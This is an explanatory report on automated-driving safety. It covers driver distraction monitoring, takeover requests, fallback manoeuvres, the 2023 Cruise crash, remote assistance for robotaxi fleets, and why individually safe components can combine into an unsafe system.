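In this invented example, a driver reads a message on a screen in short bursts. The resetting timer has a threshold of 3 seconds. The running total has a limit of 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and it clears when the driver looks ahead for 2 seconds.

| Time | Driver looks at | Resetting timer at the end | Running total at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2.5 s | Screen | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
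| 2.5–3 s | Road | 0 s | 2.5 s |
| 3–5 s | Screen | 2 s | 4.5 s |
| 5–6 s | Road | 0 s | 4.5 s |
| 6–8.5 s | Screen | 2.5 s | 7 s |
| 8.5–9 s | Road | 0 s | 7 s |
| 9–11 s | Screen | 2 s | 9 s |
| 11–12 s | Road | 0 s | 9 s |
| 12–14.5 s | Screen | 2.5 s | Reaches 10 s at 13 s: **warning** |

The resetting timer never reaches 3 seconds, so the driver could continue like this indefinitely without a warning. The running total produces a warning after 13 seconds. By then, a car at 110 km/h has travelled about 400 metres, and the driver has watched the road for only 3 seconds.

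The reset time matters as much as the limit. If the driver's look at the road after 5 seconds lasts 2 seconds instead of 1, the total resets to zero. The later glances away add up to only 7 seconds, so the system gives no warning, although the driver has looked away for 11.5 of 15.5 seconds. Without a reset, the total would have reached 10 seconds at the 14-second mark.

A running total of the time a driver spends looking away cannot replace a timer on each glance. If an otherwise attentive driver looks away once for 3.5 seconds, the timer produces a warning, but the running total is far below its limit. A single long glance is dangerous in itself. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances of more than 2 seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash.

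### The price of a strict rule

A threshold of 2 seconds would catch more dangerous glances, but it would also produce warnings for drivers who take slightly too long to read a navigation map. Adding up the time spent on separate glances can produce warnings for careful drivers. Suppose a driver waiting to change lanes in heavy traffic looks at the mirror for 1 second, then at the road for 1 second, and keeps alternating. If mirror glances count as looking away, the total reaches 10 seconds after 19 seconds, and the car issues a warning.

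When lapses are rare, false alarms make up a larger share of the warnings. In another invented example, a driver has 50 dangerous lapses in 100 hours and the monitor detects 45 of them. If it also gives one false warning an hour, 100 of its 145 warnings (69%) are wrong, and the driver has good reason to ignore them. With one false warning every ten hours, 10 of 55 (18%) are wrong.

Euro NCAP therefore lets manufacturers use different rules for glances that are part of driving, such as those at mirrors. For these glances, it awards points for making emergency braking, collision warnings or lane support more sensitive while the driver looks away, but none for warning the driver about the glance itself. Collision warning or emergency braking must act at least 0.2 seconds earlier than for an attentive driver, which is 5.6 metres of travel at 100 km/h. The change must take effect within 1 second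 of the driver looking away, and a driver who looks back in time does not notice it.

Laboratories also drive each car on public roads and note irrelevant alerts, such as a distraction warning while the driver is watching the road. Euro NCAP can withhold points if the problems are serious enough. Drivers must not be able to turn down the monitor's sensitivity or switch it off with a single brief press.

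Some evidence suggests that drivers tolerate warnings. In an IIHS survey of frequent Level 2 users, some found attention reminders annoying, but the vast majority found them helpful and felt safer with them, according to Electronic Design's *Study Finds Drivers Treat Partially Automated Vehicles as Self-Driving*. A survey of frequent users would not include people who stopped using their system because of the warnings.

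The harm depends on what an annoyed driver switches off. Going back from Level 2 to manual driving may not reduce safety much, given Cicchino's crash comparison, but a driver who switches off distraction warnings loses their protection in manual driving too.

### What drivers learn from warnings

The 14 drivers in the Tesla study had never used a Level 2 system before, and each had a 2020 Model 3 for a month. If the car did not detect enough force on the wheel, Autopilot displayed a message and then added sounds. As a last resort, it slowed the car and locked the driver out of automated steering for the rest of the trip. Mueller and colleagues published the study in *Transportation Research Part F* in 2025.

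In 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 first-stage hands-off warnings, an average of one every 3.2 miles (5 km). Some drivers received far more than others. Only 72 of the warnings escalated further.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles (estimated) | 262 | 331 |
| Warnings that escalated, per 1,000 miles (estimated) | 4.2 | 1.5 |
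| Lockouts, total | 9 | 1 |

The drivers learned to respond before a warning escalated, but they did not become more engaged. Between the first week and the fourth, the share of time around first-stage warnings that they spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The share they spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 points. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel again sooner after a warning ended.

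The message itself distracted drivers. It appeared silently on the central display, and drivers looked at the road 56% of the time while it was showing, compared with 77% in the ten seconds before. A sound or vibration would have given them less reason to look down.

One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall in lockouts is weak evidence about drivers in general. The study also had no comparison group without warnings, so it shows how people adapted to this system but not whether they would have taken their hands off even more without it. The monitor did not use a camera, so the results may not apply to warnings based on gaze.

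Similarly, Mueller and colleagues cite work by Atwood and colleagues, who found that after fairly brief exposure to attention reminders, people can learn when to expect them. Drivers in the Volvo trial around Boston also became more distracted, despite hands-off warnings.

It is uncertain whether this pattern makes crashes more or less likely. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* points out that longer lapses are more dangerous, so replacing them with shorter ones should help. But if short lapses become frequent enough, the moments of attention between them have little value. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the car should consider a driver's earlier warnings and escalate sooner if the driver keeps disengaging. Drivers would then find it harder to time their lapses around the warnings.

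The IIHS rates such safeguards in Level 2 cars. According to the NTSB, the IIHS tests how accurately a system tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects a driver holding a phone-sized object, and whether its hands-on check resists tampering. A good rating is evidence of a sound design, but it does not measure crashes. The NTSB also notes that the IIHS and Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, have rated some of the same vehicles differently, so experts do not yet agree on how to judge a Level 2 system.

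### The rules in late 2026

The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) set the thresholds. The table compares them with Euro NCAP's voluntary thresholds and the Mach-E's.

| | Single look away | Repeated short looks |
|---|---|---|
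| EU law, at 50 km/h or more | 3.5 s | No rule required |
| EU law, at 20 to 50 km/h | 6 s | No rule required |
| Euro NCAP, July 2026 | 3 to 4 s | 10 s within 30 s |
| 2022 Ford Mach-E | 5 s | Not counted |

The EU's limits apply to a gaze directed well below the windscreen, and the car may take 1.5 seconds longer in difficult conditions that the manufacturer has declared. The warning must combine a visual signal with a sound or a vibration. The driver may switch it off, but it comes back on each time the car starts.

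EU law is less demanding than Euro NCAP about which drivers the system must work for. The authorities' spot checks need only one test driver, who by default has no glasses, hat or facial hair. The law requires manufacturers to minimise false alarms and forbids the system from identifying the driver from biometric data. In March 2026 a UN forum adopted a regulation based on these EU rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

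A car may suspend the EU warning while a Level 2 system with its own suitable driver monitoring is active. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, requires the system to check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, that the driver's eyes are on the road, or both. The system must also warn a disengaged driver and stop the car if the driver remains unresponsive. The car may not start a lane change while giving such a warning.

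The regulation defines disengagement as an inability to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene. Monitoring the driver's hands and eyes gives only indirect evidence of this, as UNECE acknowledges, so a system can meet the monitoring rules and still fail to detect a disengaged driver.

GlobalAutoRegs reports that a working party adopted a draft revision of the UN rules in 2026, and that an April proposal would let cars stop prompting drivers to hold the wheel on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. Without the hands-on check, cars would depend more on their cameras to monitor the driver. Norway welcomed better driver monitoring but objected that more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres started by the car could bring Level 2 too close to automated driving.

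The United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring. In March 2026 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require driver monitoring in all new cars capable of Level 2 automation. The monitors would have to warn about accumulated short glances and distinguish attention to the road from attention to objects between the driver and the road. NHTSA has told the NTSB that it has the expertise to write a standard and is continuing its research.

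### From watching to being able to take over

A Level 2 monitor has to check whether the driver is watching the road now, while a Level 3 monitor has to check whether the driver could take over within the time budget. The same behaviour can therefore be unacceptable at one level and fine at the other.

| Driver's behaviour | Level 2: supervising? | Level 3: able to take over in time? |
|---|---|---|
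| Watches the road, hands on the wheel | Probably | Probably |
| Faces the road, mind elsewhere | No, but looks the same to a camera | Probably |
| Watches a film on the car's display | No | Probably |
| Types on a handheld phone | No | Probably, but more slowly |
| Sleeps | No | Cannot be assumed |
| Has left the driver's seat | No | No |

A Level 3 monitor needs different evidence, such as whether the driver is awake, in the seat and within reach of the controls, and what they are holding. It then has to predict whether the driver would respond in time, which meant within 7 seconds in the earlier example with a 10-second budget. Most people with a phone in their hands would manage that, but someone waking from deep sleep might not.

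This prediction is easier to test than a judgement about attention at Level 2, where nobody can directly observe whether a driver who faces the road is paying attention. A manufacturer can test the prediction by issuing takeover requests to drivers whom the monitor has classified as ready and counting how many take over safely in time.

If the monitor detects that a Level 3 driver has fallen asleep, the car should try to wake the driver immediately, while it can still drive itself, because the next problem may leave the driver only seconds to take over.

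No monitor will catch every case. Suppose, again with invented figures, that without a monitor the driver would be asleep for one takeover request in 1,000, and that the monitor detects and wakes 95% of these drivers beforehand. A fleet that issues a million requests a year would still send 50 of them to sleeping drivers.

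## What the car does when nobody takes over

Some takeover requests will go unanswered because the driver is asleep, ill or out of the seat, and a driverless taxi has no driver to take over. The car then needs a fallback, a manoeuvre that ends in a "minimal risk condition". *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that this term overstates the requirement. J3016 requires a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, but not the lowest risk available. A design team still has to choose where the car stops and how it gets there.

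### Choosing a stopping place

The fallbacks that end in a safer place usually need more of the car to be working.

| Fallback | What it needs | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down and stay in lane | Forward sensing, steering, brakes, and power for as long as the car keeps moving | Fast traffic behind; a fault that is getting worse |
| Stop in lane | Brakes, power, and enough steering and sensing to follow the lane for a few seconds | Motorway lanes, bends, tunnels, junctions, railway crossings; an ambulance behind |
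| Pull onto the shoulder | All of the above, plus sensing to the side and rear and a way to find a free shoulder | Busy lanes to cross; cyclists or parked vehicles; a person under the car |
| Continue to a safe exit | Nearly full driving ability for several minutes, and a route | Any fault in perception, steering or brakes |

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, used a five-grade scale of this kind, which appears in a technical report it filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). A car with a grade 1 fault kept working until the end of its shift. At grade 2 it finished its trip under tighter limits and returned to the depot, and at grade 3 it pulled over. At grade 4 a backup system slowed the car gradually while steering it clear of places such as junctions. At grade 5 the car stopped quickly in its lane. The scale matches each manoeuvre to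 what the car can still do, but the car with the worst fault therefore stops in the most exposed place.

An invented example shows how the best choice depends on the fault. A car stops in a motorway lane that carries 1,000 vehicles an hour, and a recovery crew takes 30 minutes to arrive. In that time, 500 drivers have to notice the car and avoid it. If one in 10,000 fails, the chance of a collision is about 5%. Stopping on the shoulder is much safer if the lane change carries a risk of 0.1% and one in 200,000 passing vehicles drifts into the stopped car, which gives a total risk of 0.35% (0.1% + 500/200,000).

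If the fault has disabled the sensors that cover the side and rear, the lane change might carry a risk of 10%, and stopping in lane becomes the better choice. A faster recovery crew, arriving in 10 minutes, also reduces the risk of stopping in lane from 5% to 1.7%.

### Fallbacks that share the fault

A fallback cannot work if it relies on the component that has just failed. For example, a car that has lost track of its position on the map cannot drive to the nearest shoulder marked on that map, because it needs its position to find the shoulder. Similarly, a backup computer is useless if it draws power from the same failed battery as the main one. Both are examples of common-cause failure.

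To find any component whose failure would rule out every fallback, a designer can take each component in turn, cross out the fallbacks that need it, and see whether any remain. Stopping in lane is usually the last one left. The main computer can keep storing a short stopping path, which a simple backup controller can follow for a few seconds without cameras. However, the stored path is based on the last sensor data, so it will not allow for a pedestrian who steps out afterwards. The designer also has to repeat the check for faults that occur during the fallback, such as a loss of steering halfway through a lane change.

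This method deals with components that stop working. It does not help when every component works but the software has misread the scene, because the same software chooses the fallback.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco entered a crossing against the signal and paused in a traffic lane. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody on board. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled forward with her underneath. The timeline below combines Koopman's account with the technical report Cruise commissioned from the engineering consultancy Exponent.

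| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane; the car is about 6.55 metres short of the point where it will hit her |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car commands braking and steering, at 19.1 mph (31 km/h) |
| 0 s | It hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It stops |
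| 1.83 s | It starts to move again |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see the car already pulling over |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest about 20 feet (6 metres) further on |

The car reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h) while dragging her. Exponent traced this movement to a chain of software decisions. The collision detection system used an inaccurate track of the object's position to estimate which part of the car had been hit, and it classified the crash as a side collision. That classification triggered an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over out of traffic, instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed where it was, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position as a stopping place.

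The collision software got the pedestrian's location wrong. According to Exponent, recognising her more reliably would not have prevented the pullover, because the software already treated everything that was not a vehicle as a person. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

The car stopped because one rear wheel had turned a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a mechanical fault. Koopman notes that the pullover could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). The fault check limited the harm, although it did not detect that anyone was there.

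Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash. Koopman describes the problem as "functional insufficiencies", meaning that the system worked as built but could not cope with the situation. Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would probably also have hit her in the first impact, while Koopman stresses that the car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she landed in its lane. Exponent agrees with Koopman about the second movement, writing that an attentive driver would not have driven on without investigating.

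Exponent worked from Cruise's data and documents, and the published copy of its report is heavily redacted, so outsiders cannot check the thresholds in the collision software. Cruise released the report with a review of the company's conduct by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose clients include both Cruise and GM (Smith, 2024). But the main findings are unflattering to Cruise, which makes them more credible.

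Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles, and states that the updated software would have kept the car still. The fleet had driven just over 5 million miles. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance is about 39% if they happen once every 10 million miles on average, and about 5% if they happen once every 100 million. The crash therefore fits the higher rate better, though one crash is not enough to establish the rate.

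After a collision, a car that moves unnecessarily may drag someone, which is much worse than blocking a lane by staying still unnecessarily. Koopman argues that this car should have needed approval from remote staff before moving again. It moved a twentieth of a second after stopping, before remote staff could have connected to it.

### Advice and remote driving

Passing a problem to remote staff is a second kind of handover. In remote assistance, the car still drives itself, and a staff member gives it information or suggests a path. In remote driving, the staff member steers, brakes and accelerates.

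Seven US operators described their arrangements for remote staff in letters to Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, allows its staff only to advise. If nobody answers a request, the lorry makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway. Tesla wrote that its staff can drive a car directly as a last resort, but they can take control only at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less and cannot exceed 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo does not use remote drivers, but its staff can use a tool to prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. By February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

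Remote driving is useful when a car is stuck in a bad place and its software will not move it. Tesla argues that its staff can then move the car without waiting for someone to reach it. However, remote driving is sensitive to delay. For example, if the delay were 300 milliseconds each way, a car at 10 mph would travel 2.7 metres between a hazard appearing on its camera and the remote driver's command arriving, even if the driver reacted instantly.

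*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compiles the delays that companies disclosed in their letters and later correspondence. A dash means the office gives no figure.

| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case | Can staff drive the car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | — | — | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | No |
| Motional | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms to the car | — | No |
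| Nuro | 200 ms | — | No |
| Tesla | — | — | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | — | No |
| Zoox | — | 333 ms | No |

The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and says that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. For assistance, the time a person takes to understand the scene probably matters more than the network delay. According to Waymo's letter, the average time between a request and an answer is "a matter of seconds". A car at 50 km/h covers 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds but 69 metres in 5 seconds, so the scene may have changed by the time advice arrives.

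Operators reply that the car checks all advice against its own sensors and can reject it. This is central to Waymo's case in *Advice, not control*. The check works well when a cyclist enters the suggested path, because the car can detect the cyclist. It is weaker when the car asked for help because it could not interpret the scene. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation of an incident in which a remote worker gave a Waymo car incorrect information and the car then illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

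Remote workers see only what the car's sensors capture, so a dirty lens or a blind spot under the bumper affects them too. In the Cruise crash, the first video sent to remote staff was a three-second clip showing only the collision. Remote workers also start on each problem without knowing what led up to it, much like the plant operators in Bainbridge's paper. A Waymo agent, for example, answers one request and then returns to a pool to wait for a request from another car.

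About 70 Waymo agents were on duty at any time in February 2026, roughly half of them in the Philippines, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. Agents do not watch cars continuously, and Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, so the ratio is less alarming than it looks. Outsiders would need to know how many requests arrive and how long each takes to judge whether 70 agents are enough. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to Markey's office. Markey (2026) has asked NHTSA to investigate.

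### When many cars ask at once

Average workload is a poor guide to staffing, because one event can make many cars ask for help at once. In an invented example, ten agents each take 30 seconds per request, so the team can answer 20 a minute. Ordinary demand is 10 a minute. Then traffic lights fail across a district, and for five minutes the cars there send an extra 60 requests a minute.

Requests now arrive at 70 a minute and the backlog grows by 50 a minute. After five minutes 250 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait 12.5 minutes (250/20). When demand returns to normal, the team cuts the backlog by only 10 requests a minute, so it needs another 25 minutes to clear it. The table compares this with three variations, assuming that requests arrive evenly and that every car stays in the queue until the team answers its request.

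| Arrangement | Cars waiting after 5 minutes | Wait for the last car | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, 30 s per request | 250 | 12.5 min | 25 min |
| 20 agents, 30 s per request | 150 | 3.75 min | 5 min |
| 10 agents, 30 s; cars resolve 80% of the extra requests themselves | 10 | 0.5 min | 1 min |
| 10 agents, 60 s per request | 300 | 30 min | Never, at that pace |

Removing most of the requests helps more than doubling the staff. The last row is the most worrying because requests may well take longer to handle in these conditions. Stopped cars create jams, and jammed junctions are harder to interpret on a screen.

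An operator can also limit the number of cars on the road. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its staff are and, when necessary, makes fewer taxis available, brings in more staff or moves work to another centre. Spare centres protect against a failure at one site, but not against a surge that exceeds the capacity of all of them. If a mobile network fails and every car that loses its connection pulls over, a whole fleet may look for parking at the same time.

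### The San Francisco power cut

A real surge came on Saturday 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the cut affected 130,000 customers at one point, and describes videos of Waymo cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

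Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. It also acknowledges that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion in some places. Waymo then paused its service in the area, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

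The company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. After the larger outage, it began sending all its cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for emergency crews. The software change resembles the third row of the table. It should shorten the queue, but it removes a human check from some crossings, so it is an improvement only if the cars' own decisions there are good enough.

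The 7,000 crossings are weak evidence of how well the fallback worked, because Waymo's account omits how many cars got stuck and how long they waited. A test of one car at one dark junction would probably have gone well, because an agent would have been free to answer within seconds. The failure appeared only when hundreds of cars might need the same few agents.

### In the way of emergency crews

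A stop that is safe for a car's passengers can still block a fire engine. Such incidents had already strained Cruise's relationship with San Francisco before the company's 2023 crash, according to Koopman, and one of its cars had collided with a fire truck that summer.

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to all developers of driverless systems about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency crews (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called this a functional insufficiency, the term Koopman had used about Cruise, and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

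He told developers to focus their resources on the problem immediately and said the agency would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions. The letter does not name any company or say how many incidents occurred, so readers cannot tell from it whether the problem is growing faster than the fleets. It threatens enforcement in general terms, but The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* notes that it specifies no penalties.

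The agency's response includes work on national performance standards and on its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*. Waymo said after the power cut that it had trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars, which helps firefighters move a stopped car but does not improve the car's ability to recognise a flare.

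The obvious lesson of the Cruise crash is that a car should stay still after a collision in case someone is underneath, but a fire crew may need it to move at once. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, with or without confirmation from staff, but it does not explain how a car rules out a person underneath. One workable rule would be to keep the car still after any contact that might involve a person until someone at the scene has looked underneath and released it.

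### What an assessor should ask to see

Assessors should watch the fallback happen. In a Level 3 car, they should ignore takeover requests in several places, including a bend, a tunnel and a road with no shoulder, and record where the car stops. They should then disable sensors, computers, power supplies and the network connection one at a time, both before the fallback begins and halfway through it.

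A post-collision test needs a deliberate error in the map and a dummy lying low against the car, where the car's main sensors detect objects poorly. The car passes if it stays still. The manufacturer should also show what would allow the car to move again and how often it stays still after harmless bumps.

To test remote assistance, the assessor should delay the video, cut the connection in the middle of a request and have staff give wrong advice, such as a path past a stopped school bus. A fleet simulation should send requests from hundreds of cars to only as many agents as work a quiet night shift. The operator should report the longest waits as well as the average, and show what each car does while it waits. In real service, it should also record how many requests it receives per thousand miles and how often the advice is wrong.

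Finally, the assessor should time firefighters who have never seen the car as they try to get it out of their way, then repeat the test with the remote connection switched off.

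## Why safe components can make an unsafe system

Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the Cruise crash in San Francisco. Crashes like this are a problem for the usual way of developing a car, in which separate teams test separate components and then combine them. Safe components make a safe system under certain conditions, but these tend not to hold in driving.

### The rule for combining components

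Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, apply a rule called assume-guarantee reasoning to an aeroplane that steers itself along a taxiway. A neural network estimates the aeroplane's position from camera images, and a controller steers by those estimates. The rule has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The controller keeps the aeroplane on the taxiway whenever assumption A holds. Here A is a condition on the position estimates, such as a limit on their errors.
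2. The camera and the network always ensure A.
3. Therefore the whole system keeps the aeroplane on the taxiway.

The researchers establish the controller's part by computation. They first check the controller with perfect position estimates, which exposes faults unrelated to perception. An algorithm then works backwards from every state in which the aeroplane leaves the taxiway and rules out the sequences of estimates that lead there. The result is the weakest assumption about the perception system that is enough to keep the aeroplane on the taxiway, so any system that violates it can let the aeroplane leave.

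They do not prove that the camera and network ensure A, and they call such a proof infeasible. The network is too complex, and nobody can write an exact model of the camera, the light and the weather. A car with learned perception has the same problem, so its developers have to rely on tests, which can show only that A holds most of the time.

A weaker form of the rule still works when assumption A sometimes fails. If the controller's part is proved and A fails on 1 trip in 10,000, the system misses its goal on at most 1 trip in 10,000. If the proof needs five such assumptions, the limit is the sum of their failure rates, 1 in 2,000. Adding the rates is valid even when the failures are related, but multiplying them, which produces the very small figures quoted for backup systems, requires the failures to be independent.

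### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

In this invented example, a planner never hits a stopped car if perception detects the car at least 100 metres away and reports it within 0.2 seconds. At 90 km/h, the automated car travels 5 metres before the report arrives and another 62.5 metres while braking to a stop at 5 metres per second squared. That leaves more than 30 metres to spare, and the perception and planning teams both pass their tests.

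On a wet road, the car may be able to brake at only 3 metres per second squared. It then needs 104 metres to stop but has only 95, so it hits the stopped car at about 27 km/h. Perception met its requirement and the planner worked as designed. The design also assumed a braking rate, but nobody had listed that assumption, and the test track was dry, so testing didn't expose it.

*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap between a planner and a controller. The researchers adapted openpilot, an open-source Level 2 system, to follow routes in simulations reconstructed from real road scenes. The simulator's controller is designed to match the planned positions and has no penalty for steering. When a plan required more braking than the brakes could deliver, the controller steered instead and spun the car. This happened in 32 of 433 scenes when the researchers sent the plans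 straight to the controller, and in none when they added a layer that kept the planned speeds within the car's braking limits.

### Inputs unlike the test data

A test result supports an assumption only for inputs like those in the test. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) lists seven sources of uncertainty in learned perception, and a high test score does not rule out several of them. The test scenes may not cover the whole operational design domain. The people who labelled the data may have disagreed about what counts as a pedestrian. The sensors in deployed vehicles may also be aligned or calibrated differently from those used in development.

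Correct calibration does not always solve the problem. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) moved a published vehicle detector to a car with five cameras and supplied the new cameras' exact positions and angles. The detector scored 0.041 for average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding real vehicles without reporting false ones. Its network was still tuned to the height and frame rate of the cameras it had been trained with. When cameras take pictures more often, for example, small errors in position can make a parked vehicle appear to move. Correcting for such differences without retraining the detector raised its score to 0.420.

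### Errors that build on themselves

Many component tests use recorded inputs, so a component's mistake does not affect the inputs that follow. On the road, the car's actions change its speed and what its sensors detect.

Zhu and colleagues traced one such error in a planner they had trained to improve a score for complete plans several seconds long. The car, however, carries out only the first half second or so of each plan before making another. The trained planner's first segment was 0.70 metres per second faster than the car's current speed. Errors of this kind hardly affected the score, which changed by less than 0.001 on average when the researchers made the first segment of a human driver's recorded path 1 metre per second faster.

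When the vehicle is moving, each new plan starts from the higher speed and adds to it again. If nothing counteracted the error, seven plans in a row would add almost 5 metres per second, or about 18 km/h, in less than 4 seconds. The researchers changed the training so that the speed resulting from one plan carried over to the next, and the error fell to −0.07 metres per second.

### Functions with conflicting aims

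Two functions can each meet their requirements and still give the car incompatible commands. In a hypothetical example, emergency braking commands a deceleration of 8 m/s² while a collision-avoidance function commands a swerve that needs 5 m/s² of sideways acceleration. The tyres can provide at most 9 m/s² in any direction on this road, which is enough for either command alone, but the two together need 9.4 m/s² (√(8² + 5²)). The tyres slide, and the car may neither stop nor turn as intended.

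A rule that always gives braking priority would prevent the slide, but it would be wrong when only a swerve can avoid a pedestrian. To write a better rule, engineers need to know what each function is meant to do and which maneuvers the road allows.

The aims of a single function can also conflict. At high speed, the Mach-E's cruise control does not slow for some stationary vehicles, to avoid braking suddenly for signs and bridges. That choice is defensible if the driver or the emergency braking reliably deals with stopped vehicles, so its safety depends on the rest of the system.

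### Two sensors that miss the same car

Engineers often add a backup in case a component fails. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1 stopped car in 10,000, and the automated car brakes if either sensor detects one. If their misses are independent, both miss the same stopped car once in 100 million (10,000 × 10,000).

Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's misses have a cause that also defeats the other sensor. Both sensors then miss about 1 car in 200,000 (5% of 1 in 10,000). That is 500 times as many as if their misses were independent, although each sensor's own test result is unchanged. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several supposedly separate safeguards.

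The table extends the example, again with invented figures. It assumes that a shared cause defeats every sensor present.

| Arrangement | Stopped cars missed if misses are independent | Stopped cars missed if 5% of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two sensors, either can trigger braking | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| Three sensors, any can trigger braking | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 200,000 |
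| Two sensors, both must detect the car | 1 in 5,000 | About 1 in 5,100 |

A third sensor adds almost nothing if it can fail from the same cause as the first two. A different kind of sensor or a separate power supply may therefore help more than another copy of the same equipment. The shared cause can also be in software, such as an error in the program that merges the sensor data, or the same gaps in the images used to train two neural networks.

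The bottom row resembles the Mach-E's emergency braking. Requiring radar and camera to agree reduces false braking, but the pair misses more stopped cars than one sensor would alone, because a miss by either sensor prevents braking.

Testing the sensors separately cannot show how often they miss the same stopped car. A team has to record both sensors facing the same cars and count the misses they share. If the second sensor misses 5% of the cars that the first one misses, the team needs about 60 misses by the first sensor to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one shared miss. If the first sensor misses 1 stopped car in 10,000, collecting those 60 misses takes about 600,000 stopped cars.

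### The driver as a component

A Level 2 car and its supervisor are also a pair of safeguards, and improving the car can make the supervisor less careful, as an earlier example showed. Suppose the car makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 miles and the supervisor misses 1 error in 100, so one error per million miles goes unhandled. Engineers then improve the car so that it errs only once in 100,000 miles, but the supervisor gets bored and misses 1 error in 10. The rate of unhandled errors is still one per million miles. If the supervisor had stayed as alert as before, the rate would have fallen to one per 10 million miles.

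Both original figures could have come from sound measurements, but the supervisor's figure depended on how often the car made errors. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would have seen one error a year with the old software and one in ten years with the new. A real tenfold improvement in the software therefore removes the condition under which the supervisor caught 99 errors in 100.

Handover is therefore a composition problem. At Level 3, the driver can resume driving within the time budget if they are awake, notice the takeover request and understand the road situation. The car can hand over safely if the driver resumes in time. Each side's guarantee is one of the other's assumptions, so the safety argument can become circular. One way to avoid this is for each side to rely only on what the other has already done. For example, a car that keeps driving until it has confirmed that the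 driver is steering and attentive does not have to assume that a takeover will happen, but it still needs a fallback in case none does.

The same conditions can also make both the car and the driver fail. Low sun can dazzle a person and a camera at once, and heavy rain can hide the lane lines from both. A driver's average performance on clear roads may be a poor predictor of how well they drive in the conditions that trigger a request to take over.

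### Leveson's argument

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system. Engineers cannot tell whether a power station is safe by examining one valve, because the effect of opening the valve depends on the rest of the plant. On this view, "the camera is safe" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the car, the other components and the road.

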